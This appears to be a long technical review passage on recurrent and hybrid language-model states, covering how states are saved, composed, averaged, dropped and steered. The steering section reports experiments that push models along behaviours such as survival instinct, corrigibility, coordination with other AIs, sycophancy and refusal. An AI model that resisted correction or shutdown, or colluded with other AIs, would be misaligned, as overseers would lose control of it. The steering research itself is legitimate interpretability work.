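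A trained starting state is a good first choice when there are only a few dozen verified examples, the prompts are short, and the model already produces the desired behaviour some of the time. It adds no computation per token. Switching tasks only requires loading another file, and conversations with different starting states can share one copy of the weights. Each architecture needs its own scale factor, preferably chosen on problems in neither the training set nor the test set.

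LoRA on the projections of the recurrent layers has generally worked better than training a starting state when there are thousands of examples or the model cannot yet do the task. Merging the LoRA update into the weights changes every conversation that uses that copy of the model. Keeping it separate avoids this but adds some computation at every token.

An offset suits tasks with long inputs, where a starting state would fade before the answer begins. It scored higher than the starting state in all of the Spider comparisons and in Young's paired runs on Qwen. However, every recurrent layer has to compute Δq_t at every token, which may require changes to optimised inference code.

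The methods also differ in whether they can be changed during a conversation. A starting state must be set before the first token, so applying a new one means reprocessing the whole text. An offset that affects only the read can be switched on or off at any token, because the layer's own state never contains Δ. But switching it off does not undo the forcing it has already caused in the layers above.

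None of the three is suited to correcting a single fact, because each changes how the model responds to every input, and training adjusts all the numbers together to improve average performance. In Young's layer test, training only the last eight recurrent layers improved the model about half as much as training all of them, and the model still solved every problem it had solved before. This result favours training only those eight layers when avoiding damage matters more than the largest gain, but it comes from only one run.

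## Saving, loading and combining states

A starting state can also be made by having the model read a text once and saving the state it reaches. Any number of later runs can then start from that saved state. For a single text and an unchanged model, it is exactly the state the model would reach by reading the text again. Combining the states of several texts read separately is harder, and in a model with more than one layer, the known methods only approximate the state the model would have reached by reading the texts together.

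### Saving and restoring one state

The weights, the complete state and the next token determine everything the model computes next, so loading a complete state has the same effect as rereading the text. *Execution-State Capsules* (2026), which presents a system for running models on small devices, tests this by saving a run's state, overwriting every array with an unrelated prompt's run, and then restoring the saved copy. With greedy decoding, the restored run produced exactly the same tokens as an uninterrupted one. If the saved copy had lacked an array, that array would still have held data from the unrelated prompt, which would probably have changed the output.

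Two different states can produce the same tokens, because greedy decoding hides any difference too small to change the top-ranked token. *Validating Hybrid-State Cache Recovery for GLM-5.3-Flash with vLLM and LMCache* (2026) warns against inferring identical states, or identical future output, from a limited number of matching tokens.

Common software already saves and restores states. *Tandem* (2026) describes how llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models, handles hybrids. Its server finds the point where a new prompt diverges from the previous one. It can cut an attention cache back to that point but not a recurrent state, so it loads the newest state saved at or before that point, aligns the attention cache with it, and reprocesses the shared tokens from there to the point of divergence. Each saved state holds about 50 MiB of recurrent state, and the server saves one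 only at user-message boundaries and near the end of a prompt. Reloading a state from before an unwanted record and reprocessing the later text would also delete that record.

Omitting even a small part of the state can cause errors in a restored run. In the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, which *LatentPort* (2026) examines, the convolution arrays make up only 1.5 MiB of the roughly 178 MiB of state after about 4,000 tokens. Without these arrays, each layer would compute the next three tokens' keys and values as if nothing had come before them. It would then write the faulty results into the recurrent state, where they would remain even after the convolution no longer needed the missing inputs.

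Losing the attention cache does far more damage than losing the recurrent state, at least to simple recall. In *DASC*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) hid a fact in a long text, saved the state, and set either the attention cache or the recurrent state to zero before asking for the fact. Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear never found it without the attention cache, but found it 99% and 100% of the time, respectively, without the recurrent state.

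Harder tasks do need the recurrent state. Yu and colleagues estimated from the weights how many tokens each part of the state takes to decay to 0.1% of its original size, and saved only the parts that decay slowest. In Kimi Linear, dropping the parts that decay within 16 tokens lowered scores on six reasoning and memory tasks by at most 1.3 percentage points. Dropping those that decay within 64 tokens lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 61.9% to 55.8%.

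A state is also tied to the weights that produced it. The two Qwen3.5 models in *LatentPort* have state arrays of the same shape, so a state saved from one would load into the other without an error. But the second model's queries would not match the keys the first model computed, so *LatentPort* learns a mapping between the two models' states instead of copying the arrays.

Rounding can also affect whether a restored state reproduces the output of a full pass. Serving software usually processes a long prompt in chunks and updates the recurrent state once per chunk. Moving the chunk boundaries changes the order of the floating-point operations, and therefore the rounding. *Execution-State Capsules* found that restoring a state and appending text reproduced a full pass token for token if the state was saved at a chunk boundary. Processing other users' requests in the same batch can also change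 the rounding, so a result that repeats under identical conditions may not repeat under a different load.

### Averaging states

The simplest way to combine saved states is to average them. Pióro, Wołczyk and colleagues (2024), in *State Soup*, did this with Mamba-2.8B on six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating an English word into French. The model read lists of solved examples, and its state after each list served as a record of the task.

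They first checked whether the task could be identified from such states. They plotted states from lists of 16 examples with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, and states from the same task formed clusters. They then built a library of ten states per task, each from 32 examples. After the model had read only two examples, the library state nearest to its new state (by cosine similarity in layer 32 of 64) usually came from the same task, and for some tasks one example was enough.

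The task is therefore easy to identify from the state, but the state may not contain a usable solution, because states from tasks that Mamba cannot learn also formed clusters. The states may cluster partly because lists of countries and lists of verbs contain different words.

Averaging gives better evidence that the states are useful. Pióro and colleagues divided 32 examples into equal groups, had the model read each group separately, and averaged the resulting states. Averaging worked poorly when each state came from a single example, but with four examples per state it matched or slightly outperformed reading the examples in one sequence. When the model had seen only a few examples of a task, retrieving the nearest state from the library and averaging it with the model's own state improved its answers.

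Pióro and colleagues also combined states from different tasks. When they took a weighted average of a state from counting in English and one from translating into French, the model continued the count with "quinze", French for fifteen. They report this as a single observation, without a success rate.

Averaging states preserves tasks better than facts. States from the same task share a pattern, which the average keeps, while details that differ between the examples partly cancel out. A fact that appears in only one of n texts keeps 1/n of its strength and competes with everything the other states return for the same query.

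*Studying the Soupability of Documents in State Space Models* (Jafari, Bergen and colleagues, 2025) tested averaging document states on HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from two Wikipedia passages. An unmodified Mamba-2 model with 8 billion parameters answered 15.4% of the questions exactly after reading the two passages together, and 8.7% from the average of their states. Adding eight irrelevant passages lowered these scores to 5.0% and 1.7%.

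Fine-tuning on averages of five passages raised the averaging scores to 55.8% for two passages and 38.7% for ten, though some of that gain must come from learning the expected form of the answers. When Jafari and colleagues trained only the part of the model that answers and left the part that reads the passages unchanged, the scores were still 51.8% and 28.0%, so a model can learn to use averages of ordinary states.

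This ability does not extend far beyond the number of states used in training. In another test, fine-tuned models had to find one value among many in a text of about 4,000 tokens. A model trained on averages of two states scored 87.0% when the text was split into two parts, 45.7% with eight parts and 0% with 32. Training on eight parts raised the eight-part score to 83.6%, but the 32-part score was only 15.8%.

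### Composing states in order

An average ignores that later text changes what earlier text left behind. The recurrence provides a rule that takes this into account. Suppose a segment has n tokens and the state before it is P. The segment multiplies P by the product of its transitions, T = A₁A₂…A_n. Starting from zero, like the prefixes in the previous section, it would produce the state E = Σ_i b_i A_{i+1}…A_n. Because the recurrence is linear in the state, the two parts add:

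S_n = P·T + E

If the layer's inputs stay the same, T and E do not depend on P. Someone can therefore compute them once and use them after any prefix. For two segments in a row, substituting P·T₁ + E₁ for the state before the second segment gives

(P·T₁ + E₁)T₂ + E₂ = P·T₁T₂ + (E₁T₂ + E₂)

The combined segment therefore has the pair (T₁T₂, E₁T₂ + E₂). As *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) points out, this works for any update whose transition and write do not depend on the incoming state. That includes every rule in the first section's table, although Mamba-1 needs a separate T for each row.

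For example, let P be the state that stores (3, 1) under the key (1, 0), with rows (3, 0) and (1, 0). Let the segment consist of two delta-rule writes with β = 1 and no decay: (1, 2) under (0.6, 0.8), then (2, 0) under (0, 1). Multiplying the two transitions and running the segment from zero gives

- T with rows (0.64, 0) and (−0.48, 0);
- E with rows (0.6, 2) and (1.2, 0).

P·T has rows (1.92, 0) and (0.64, 0), so P·T + E has rows (2.52, 2) and (1.84, 0). Processing the two tokens one at a time from P gives the same state. Adding the two saved states would give (3.6, 2) and (2.2, 0), because P + E omits the erasure that the segment applies to P.

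The error from that omission grows with the segment's length. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Hypic* that, in a layer with a constant decay of about 0.999 per token, plain addition misstates the earlier segment's contribution by 22% after 256 tokens and 63% after 1,024.

Pióro and colleagues had already tried this composition on Mamba. For each of 10,000 texts, they had the model read two 100-token pieces separately and measured how well it predicted the next 100 tokens. The model predicted them better from the composed state than from the averaged state, but worse than from a state produced by reading both pieces together.

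### Removing the effect of order

The composed state E₁T₂ + E₂ gives more weight to the second text, because the second text's transition, T₂, weakens the first. This is correct for consecutive parts of one document, but passages retrieved by a search engine are often in an arbitrary order.

Liu, Achille and colleagues (2025), in *PICASO*, remove the effect of order by averaging over different orders. In Mamba-2, each head's T is the identity multiplied by a number t, the product of the segment's decay factors. For two passages, the average of the two possible orders is

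½[(t₂E₁ + E₂) + (t₁E₂ + E₁)] = ½(1 + t₂)E₁ + ½(1 + t₁)E₂

If t₁ = 0.2 and t₂ = 0.6, the first passage gets a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.6. Each passage's weight depends only on how much the other passage would have erased.

With three passages, the weight of the first is

W₁ = ⅓[1 + ½(t₂ + t₃) + t₂t₃]

The three terms correspond to the first passage coming last, in the middle, and first. The general formula follows the same pattern and needs far fewer steps than listing every order. A faster version, PICASO-R, averages only over the n rotations of one order. For three passages in the order 1, 2, 3, it gives W₁ = ⅓(1 + t₂ + t₂t₃). PICASO-R still depends slightly on the original order, but it performed almost identically to the version that averages over every order.

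Unlike plain averaging, PICASO's formula combines states differently in each head, depending on how quickly the head forgets. In heads that forget quickly, the t's are near zero and every weight is close to 1/n, so the result is close to an average. In heads that retain almost everything, the t's and the weights are near one, so the result is close to a sum.

The shortcut for all orders requires transitions whose product is the same in any order. This holds when the transitions are numbers but generally not when they are the matrices of the delta rule, so applying the idea to Gated DeltaNet would mean composing the states separately for each chosen order and then averaging the results.

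Liu, Achille and colleagues tested the method on a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, without fine-tuning. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the model predicted how an article continued, using 1 to 10 retrieved passages. On MSMARCO, it predicted the answers to search queries. The table gives the average reduction in prediction loss on WikiText, compared with using no passages, and the loss itself on MSMARCO, where lower is better.

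| How the model received the passages | WikiText, reduction in loss | MSMARCO, loss |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | none | 2.42 |
| Average of their states | 8.5% | 2.04 |
| States composed in one order | 9.2% | 1.56 |
| PICASO-R | 10.1% | 1.52 |
| Passages read as one text | 11.1% | 1.42 |

On WikiText, PICASO-R achieved 91% of the benefit of reading the passages together and was 5.4 times as fast on average, not counting the time needed to create the saved states. On MSMARCO, most of the improvement over averaging the states comes from composition, and averaging over orders adds a little more.

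Fine-tuning the model on composed states closed the remaining gap. After training on MSMARCO, its loss was 0.65 with either PICASO or the full text. Loss measures average prediction quality, not how often the model confused or lost individual facts.

### Why composition is only approximate in deep layers

The rule P·T + E assumes that the layer receives the same inputs from the segment with or without the prefix. Forcing breaks this assumption in the layers above the lowest recurrent one. If the prefix is "the patient is allergic to penicillin" and the segment is "she can take the usual dose", a higher layer could process "she" differently with the prefix present. T and E computed from the segment alone cannot capture this difference.

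Liu, Wu and colleagues measured the resulting error on a HotpotQA prompt with two passages of 536 tokens each. In the lowest layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the composed state matched the true one to about 15 decimal places. Averaged over all recurrent layers, the error was 8.9% of the state's size. They switched off the attention layers to isolate the recurrence, so this figure excludes any error from attention.

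#### How Hypic limits the error

Hypic is a serving system for prompts assembled from reusable documents, such as search results. It proceeds as follows:

1. Have the model read each document on its own and save T, E, the last inputs to the convolution, and the attention keys and values. Leave the document's first eight tokens out of all of these.
2. When a prompt includes the document, adjust the saved attention keys to their new positions.
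3. Run the first eight tokens through the whole model, starting from the state that the earlier documents have produced.
4. Apply P·T + E for the rest of the document.

Liu, Wu and colleagues obtain T by running the document with all values set to zero, starting from the identity matrix. For Gated DeltaNet, T is a full matrix for each head, so storing it for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B takes 31.4 MB per document, as much as the state itself. For Mamba-2, T would be a single number per head.

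The first eight tokens are reprocessed because the attention layers' errors are largest there. A model tends to direct a lot of attention to the first tokens of whatever it reads, so a document read separately gets this extra attention at its start even if it later appears in the middle of a prompt. Reprocessing these tokens also gives the convolution the correct preceding inputs. PICASO instead averages the convolution inputs of all passages, and *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* leaves these inputs unchanged when it rearranges blocks of text.

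Hypic averaged 37.1 points across four models and four datasets, 1.71 points lower than processing the full prompt. It scored 0.47 points higher than full processing on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 0.56 lower on the 122-billion-parameter version, but about 3.4 points lower on two Ring models, which use a constant decay. Hypic produced the first token of its answer 3.25 times as fast as a system that reuses only identical prompt beginnings.

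Adding the states without T lost 66.9% of the full score. That baseline also skipped the eight-token repair, so the loss does not come from the missing transitions alone.

#### Does accurate composition matter?

In *LinearKV*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) question whether accurate composition is needed. They cut long texts into 512-token pieces, then either composed all the saved states for the recurrent layers or loaded only the last piece's state. In both cases, they kept the attention cache of every piece and reprocessed about 20% of the tokens.

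On two hybrids with Gated DeltaNet, composing the states of several pieces worked as well as using a single piece's state. On Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, which uses Mamba-2, composition did much worse. With one method of choosing which tokens to reprocess, it kept 46.6% of the full quality, while a single piece's state kept 86.8%. The state of a randomly chosen piece worked as well as that of the last piece.

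Their explanation begins with how errors accumulate. If e_j is the error after piece j, then

e_j = e_{j-1}T_j + δ_j

where δ_j is the new error from having read piece j in isolation. Mamba-2 can only shrink the old error uniformly, while the delta rule can also overwrite it in particular directions. In one deep layer of Granite, the error grew to about twice the size of the correct state. In the two Gated DeltaNet models, it stayed below the state's size in every layer.

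The type of recurrence cannot be the whole explanation, because composition worked reasonably well in Hypic for the Ring models, which also shrink errors only uniformly. Granite's results may be worse partly because LinearKV runs the selected tokens through the recurrence a second time, even though the composed state already contains every token. When an association is written again, the delta rule mostly replaces the old one, whereas Mamba-2 adds a second copy. Hypic avoids this duplication by leaving the tokens it will reprocess out of T and E.

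The tie on the Gated DeltaNet models also affects how to read Hypic's results. If a hybrid answers equally well after losing all but one of its recurrent states, its score is weak evidence of whether those states were correct. The attention layers probably supplied most of the answers, as in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. Direct measurements of the state and tests on purely recurrent models are better ways to judge edits to the recurrent state.

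### Dropping part of the text

Composition also makes it possible to leave a segment out. *Spool* (Ning, Chabra and Balakrishnan, 2026) uses this for models that should answer questions about live video using only the most recent frames. When an old frame expires, the attention layers can delete its entries, but its effect on the recurrent state remains. Saved copies of the state do not help, because every copy made after the frame was processed includes that effect. Qwen3.5-9B took 6.3 seconds to rebuild the state by reprocessing a 128-frame window, compared with 0.2 seconds to add new frames.

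Spool saves T and E for each block of video as it arrives. If P is the state after the system prompt and the window holds blocks 1 to 4, the recurrent state after the first block expires is

((P·T₂ + E₂)T₃ + E₃)T₄ + E₄

The pair (T₁, E₁) does not appear. Spool also stores the combined pairs of neighbouring blocks in a tree to avoid repeating every multiplication each time, so the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the window's length.

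Ning and colleagues save T − I instead of T because T is often close to the identity. The 16-bit format they use would round a decay factor of 0.999 to 1, which would remove the decay, but it stores the difference of −0.001 accurately.

This removes the expired block's own writes and transitions from each layer. The forcing remains, because the model computed the later blocks' T, E and attention entries while the expired block was still in the window. Ning and colleagues compared Spool's next-token probabilities with those of a standard system that reads only the current window. The KL divergence between the two stayed near 0.04 even after 1,024 frames had expired. Without the rebuilding step, it kept growing and ended about 2.5 times as high.

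With no time limit, Spool was also about as accurate as the better of two standard systems, scoring between 1.6 points lower and 1.8 points higher in 24 tests. On questions about earlier parts of a video, rebuilding the state improved accuracy by 3.8 to 4.7 points once more than two windows' worth of frames had expired.

These are good results for keeping outdated material from disrupting answers. However, Ning and colleagues did not test whether the model could still reveal what an expired frame had shown, so the results do not establish that the frame is unrecoverable. The method also needs the T and E of every block that should remain, so a system must start saving them before anyone knows which blocks to remove.

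### Generating states with a diffusion model

*DREAMSTATE* (Xiao, 2026) generates new states without having the language model read a text. Xiao ran the 0.1-billion-parameter version of RWKV-7 on many texts, saved the final state of one layer, and trained a diffusion model to reproduce such states. During training, the diffusion model receives a saved state mixed with random noise, along with a numerical summary of the text, and predicts the noise. To generate a state, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the summary of a new prompt.

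To blend two prompts, Xiao interpolates between the noise samples that a diffusion model turns into their states. Averaging the finished states could produce one unlike any the language model normally reaches. The diffusion model is more likely to turn the blended noise into a realistic state, although Xiao does not compare the two approaches.

The evidence that these states are useful is thin. In a t-SNE plot, real states formed clusters according to the role that a prompt assigned, such as programmer or storyteller. As in State Soup, similar vocabulary could explain some of this. The only test of generated states is a table with one output for each of three starting states, for a prompt that asks for a story about perseverance:

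- A real state from an unrelated text led to general advice about storytelling.
- A generated state led to remarks about creative ideas and games, with no story and no mention of perseverance.
- A blend with a prompt about a desert and climate change led to a passage that compares a desert to a painting.

Xiao counts the third output as a success. The mention of a desert suggests that some of the second prompt's content reached the model, but with only one sample, it could be chance. Xiao also does not show what the model writes from a real state for the storyteller prompt, so readers cannot judge how much is lost by using the generated one.

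Xiao presents the state as an editable representation of knowledge, but the experiments vary only the topic and style of a whole prompt. None of them changes one fact and checks that the others remain intact. A suitable test would be to give the model several facts, replace one in the state, and then ask about all of them. Unlike generating a plausible state for a given topic, this would also require the diffusion model to preserve details that its summary of the text may not contain, such as an exact number or name.

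## Steering behaviour with a difference of average states

State steering adds a direction to the language model's existing state, whereas Xiao's diffusion model generates a new state that replaces the language model's record of everything it has read. The direction can come from ordinary text, as the language model's average state after reading examples of a behaviour minus its average state after reading examples of the opposite behaviour.

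The idea comes from contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues proposed in 2023 for the residual stream of transformers. CAA starts from questions that each have one answer showing the wanted behaviour and one showing its opposite. The prompt followed by the first answer is what *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a positive sample, and the same prompt followed by the second answer is a negative sample. The model reads both, and the experimenter records one layer's residual-stream vector at the answer. The steering vector is the average over the positive samples minus the average over the negative ones. Averaging cancels much of what is particular to each question.

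According to *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), experimenters steer a model by multiplying the vector by a chosen number and adding the result to the residual stream as the model generates text, often at every token.

### From the residual stream to the state

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, applied the same subtraction to the recurrent state. For a behaviour z and a layer ℓ, the two directions are

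act_ℓ = E[h_ℓ | z] − E[h_ℓ | not z]

state_ℓ = E[S_ℓ | z] − E[S_ℓ | not z]

Here h_ℓ is the residual-stream vector and S_ℓ is the state, both taken at the answer letter. E is the average over samples. Steering replaces S_ℓ with S_ℓ + m·state_ℓ, where m is the multiplier. A negative m pushes toward the opposite behaviour.

The two inputs of a pair are identical up to the answer letter, so both runs reach that letter with the same state S. Afterwards their states differ by

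S(A₊ − A₋) + (b₊ − b₋)

where A₊ and b₊ are the transition and write for the wanted letter, and A₋ and b₋ those for the other. In RWKV-v5, the decay factors do not depend on the input, so the first term is zero. The direction is then simply what the layer wrote for the wanted answer minus what it wrote for the other one, averaged over the questions.

In the higher layers, the state update from reading the answer letter can reflect what the letter stands for in the question, but it also reflects the letter itself. If the wanted answer is "(A)" in a fraction p of the questions, the direction includes (2p − 1) times the average difference between reading "A" and reading "B". This term is zero at p = 0.5 and a fifth of the difference at p = 0.6. If the test questions have the same imbalance, a preference for one letter will look like a change in behaviour.

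An experimenter also has to choose the layer, the multiplier m, and when to add the direction. Paulo and colleagues computed a direction for every layer and usually kept m between −3 and 3. Unlike Rimsky and colleagues, they did not rescale the directions to a common length, because the same length has different effects in different models. A multiplier of 1 therefore adds exactly the average difference, and multipliers are not directly comparable between Mamba and RWKV. For free text, they added the direction once, at the last token before the reply. They do not state when they added it in the multiple-choice tests.

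The conference version, *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (2025), adds that each Mamba block has two state arrays, one for the convolution and one for the recurrence, but does not state whether the steering changed both. The choice of array affects how long the steering lasts, because a change to the convolution array disappears after a few tokens.

### The multiple-choice experiments

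Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B and RWKV-v5 7B on chat conversations. They compared Mamba with BTLM-3B, a transformer pretrained on the same data, and RWKV with Llama-2-7B-chat. They left out the hybrid StripedHyena because it contains attention layers, so their results do not cover models such as Qwen3.5 or Kimi Linear, where an attention cache could counteract a change to the state.

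The test questions came from Rimsky and colleagues and covered seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction or modification), hallucination, myopic reward (preferring a smaller immediate reward), survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. Each question had two possible answers. One corrigibility question asks whether the model consents to using more slang, as its developers would like. The measured effect is the change in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour.

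Steering with the residual-stream direction alone worked best in the middle layers. The largest change in Mamba was 0.15, for survival instinct, and the largest in BTLM was 0.2, for hallucination. RWKV responded less than Llama on some behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. But it responded more consistently than Llama, whose response sometimes reversed as the multiplier grew.

The state direction also changed the answers of both recurrent models. Paulo and colleagues present these results in a chart and give no effect sizes in the text, so the 0.15 for Mamba does not measure the effect of state steering. Using both directions changed behaviour slightly more than using one, but for every behaviour the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. For survival instinct in Mamba, where the response was very irregular, using both slightly reduced the effect.

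Paulo and colleagues suggest that steering the residual stream already changes the state, so steering the state as well has less additional effect. This fits how the models work, since a vector added to the residual stream changes the input to the state in the layers above.

The shortfall could also come from how they summarised the results. In the residual-stream tests, they reported the layer with the largest effect for each multiplier. Suppose they did the same here, and state steering changes a probability by 0.10 in layer 10 and 0.04 in layer 20, while residual steering changes it by 0.05 and 0.12 in those layers. Even if the effects add perfectly within each layer, the largest combined effect is 0.16, in layer 20, which is less than the 0.22 from adding the two separate maxima. Comparing effects within one fixed layer would avoid this problem.

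In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) found that on Mamba-3 a residual edit can also disrupt a state edit that works on its own. They derived their directions from Jacobians instead of paired prompts.

### One addition before a story

Paulo and colleagues also steered RWKV-v5 as it generated free text. They computed each direction from a single pair of instructions, added it once, and asked for a story about dogs. With "Use French" minus "Write in English" and a multiplier of 0.5, the model wrote the story in French. With "Write about hate" minus "Write about love" and a multiplier of 1, the dogs became sullen and unwelcoming, while the reverse direction gave a story about a loving family. With formal minus casual language, a multiplier of 2 produced an ornate tale of a realm with a royal healer, and a multiplier of −2 produced a plain story about two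 playful dogs.

Changing how the reply begins may be enough to produce this effect, as with Young's starting states, so the direction does not have to persist in the state for the whole story. To separate the effect of the opening from that of the direction itself, an experimenter could add the direction, force the model to begin in English, and check whether it later switches to French.

Some of the examples also have the right style but fail to deliver the requested story about dogs. Steering with "Use the style of a text message" minus "Use the style of a novel" at a multiplier of 1 produced a short post about new AirPods that mentioned dogs only in a hashtag. At a multiplier of 2, the entire reply was "U ok?"

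Paulo and colleagues show one output for each setting, but they don't give a success rate or explain how they chose the settings. The examples show that a single addition can change the language, tone or style of a whole reply, but not how often it does so or whether it works better than putting "Use French" in the prompt, which would be the natural baseline. They also provide little evidence about the seven behaviours, since a model that picks a different letter may not act differently in open conversation.

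### One addition to the state, or one at every token

Adding a vector to the residual stream at every token applies a constant push. A vector added to the state once is strongest at the start, and the state transitions then change it. With a constant decay of 0.99 per token, 37% of it remains after 100 tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* reports that state-space models have a strong recency bias, which impairs their recall of distant information. The same bias would apply to a single addition made early in a long text.

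A one-time edit can last longer in a transformer than in a state-space model because cached keys and values do not decay, although later tokens may attend to them less. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a transformer counterpart to state steering. The method averages the differences between paired prompts' cached keys and values, typically at the last prompt token, and adds the result to the cache.

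Residual steering gives finer control during a reply because the experimenter can change the multiplier at any token. With state steering, the experimenter has to repeat the addition to prolong the effect, and the additions accumulate unless each one replaces only what has decayed since the last.

Residual steering also continues to affect the model after it is switched off. While it is on, it changes what the layers above write into their states at every token. If the change is always c and the state keeps 99% of its value from one token to the next, the changes add up to about 63c after 100 tokens, and this sum fades only gradually once steering stops.

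Undoing a state addition requires subtracting only what remains of it. In the same example, 37% of the direction remains after 100 tokens, so subtracting the full direction would leave −63% of it in the state, a push toward the opposite behaviour. Subtracting the right amount still leaves the forcing and any text the model has already written under its influence. Restoring a complete state saved just before the addition removes all of this, but also discards the reply so far.

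### How steering fails

The most visible warning is an irregular response to changes in the multiplier. A usable direction should have little effect at small multipliers, more at larger ones, and the opposite effect when the sign changes. Some levelling off is normal. RWKV-v5 normalises each head's output, so an addition to the state mainly changes the output's direction. If the existing state returns (4, 0) for a query and the steering direction returns (0, 2), multipliers of 1, 2 and 3 rotate the output by 27, 45 and 56 degrees, so each further step has less effect within that head. A response that rises, falls and rises again suggests another cause, such as noise or disruption of the layers above, and the multiplier is then no longer a reliable control.

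In the residual-stream tests, steering barely changed sycophancy or refusal in either of the smaller models. The direction may not have captured the behaviour, or the model may already have given one answer almost every time, leaving little room to make that answer more likely. Reporting the unsteered probability and testing both signs helps to distinguish these cases.

Choosing the best layer can make a useless direction look effective. Paulo and colleagues took the layer with the highest probability of the behaviour for positive multipliers and the layer with the lowest for negative ones. Random variation between layers would then produce a rise for positive multipliers and a fall for negative ones, as successful steering should. Mamba 2.8B has 64 layers. If each layer's measurement had independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest would on average be almost 0.05 above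 the true value. The real bias is probably smaller because neighbouring layers are not independent. Paulo and colleagues chart every layer for residual steering, but not for state steering. Choosing the layer on one set of questions and measuring the effect on another would remove the bias.

Paulo and colleagues measured only the intended change, so none of these tests would reveal damage to the rest of the state. The direction adds m·state_ℓ q to whatever a query q retrieves. An average over many pairs can have full rank, in which case it changes what every query retrieves. An experimenter could measure the damage by giving the model several facts, steering its tone, and then asking for the facts.

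### Activation subspace bottlenecks

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, use "steering" for a different operation. They multiply selected activations by a constant, with the aim of making the model more accurate, not of producing a particular behaviour. An activation subspace bottleneck, in their account, is a small set of activations that carries so much of a layer's information that it limits performance. They find and steer it in Mamba-130M as follows:

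1. Split each layer's weights into sparsely used parts and compute how evenly the layer uses them. This measure, an entropy, peaks at layer 20 of 24.
2. Record that layer's activations on varied text and keep the 668 of 768 coordinates that vary most.
3. Set each coordinate to zero in turn. For 435 of them, next-token accuracy falls by more than 2%, and for another 155 it changes by no more than 2% either way.
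4. While the model runs, multiply the 435 coordinates by 5 and the 155 by 2.

The method multiplies an array that has 768 numbers for each token. Mohan and colleagues call this array a hidden state, but a layer's recurrent state in this model has 1,536 × 16 = 24,576 numbers, so the method does not edit the stored state. It changes the states of the three layers above only through forcing. One of their diagrams instead marks the projection that computes Mamba's step size as the steered component. Scaling that projection would change how the layer's own state decays and takes in new content, but its output has 1,536 numbers per token, which does not match the array in their algorithm.

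Mohan and colleagues report an average gain of 8.27% over six benchmarks, which their slides describe as a gain in next-token prediction accuracy. The final version of *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* counts seven state-space models, while the abstract on the conference's page counts five. The paper reaches seven only by counting the steered Mamba and a redesigned version, Stable-Mamba, as separate models.

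The paper's results are too inconsistent to give a precise figure for the improvement. For Mamba alone, the paper reports an average improvement of 23.32% and a largest improvement of 17.5% on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, but an average cannot exceed the largest value. In another of the paper's comparisons, IFEval accuracy is 72.5% both with and without steering. On the text used for tuning, multiplying by 5 raised next-token accuracy from 47.0% to 48.5%, but multiplying by 1.5, a much smaller change, lowered it to 43.0%.

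Results are more encouraging on RULER, a set of long-context tasks, where steering raised the average from 72.6% to 78.3% for the 130-million-parameter Mamba and from 85.1% to 86.8% for the 2.8-billion version. The reason for these gains is less clear. In a separate test on the smallest model, setting all the selected coordinates to zero at once raised accuracy from 63.5% to 78.0%, so removing these activations helped more than amplifying them did on the tuning text. Mohan and colleagues attribute both effects to a fragile bottleneck that concentrates too much information. If so, the gains come from disturbing that layer and give little guidance on which direction to add to a state to produce a chosen behaviour.

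## Replacing one concept with another in the state

An editor can also find a direction by calculating how a small change in the state would change the words that follow, which requires no examples of opposite behaviours. Wang and Reid used this method to find a direction for each word, then tried to replace one concept with another, such as Canada with Brazil, in a running model. They edited Mamba-1 (2.8 billion parameters); Mamba-2 (2.7 billion); Mamba-3 (1.5 billion), whose transitions also rotate the state; and Nemotron-3.5, a 30-billion-parameter hybrid. For comparison, they included Pythia-2.8B, a transformer in which they could edit only the residual stream.

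### The Jacobian lens

The method comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, who developed it for the residual stream. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, which gives the change in each output per small change in each input. Here the input is the residual-stream vector h at one layer and token, and the outputs are the final layer's vectors at that token and later ones. The lens works as follows:

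1. Run the model on a text and compute the Jacobian from h to the final layer.
2. Average it over many tokens and 1,000 texts, which gives one matrix J per layer.
3. To read a vector h, compute Jh and convert it to word scores, as the model does with its real final vector.

The conversion uses a fixed vector u_w for each vocabulary item w. Apart from a normalisation, the score of w is u_wᵀJh, the dot product of h with Jᵀu_w, so Jᵀu_w is the direction for w at this layer. Gurnee and colleagues average over texts to separate a general tendency to say a word from the word's use in one particular text.

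Wang and Reid extended the lens to the recurrent state. Let z be one coordinate of the final layer's vectors, summed over the current and later tokens. In the notation used here, the derivative of z with respect to S_t is a matrix with the same shape as the state:

G_t = p_t q_tᵀ + G_{t+1}A_{t+1}ᵀ

The vector p_t is the derivative of z with respect to the head's output o_t. The first term is the effect of the state through the current read, and the second is its effect through later states. Since p_t accounts for every layer above, the lens also includes forcing, as far as a linear approximation can. Wang and Reid compute G_t backwards from the last token, average it over tokens and texts for each coordinate z, and flatten the result into one vector. The readout-only lens is a simpler version that keeps only the first term.

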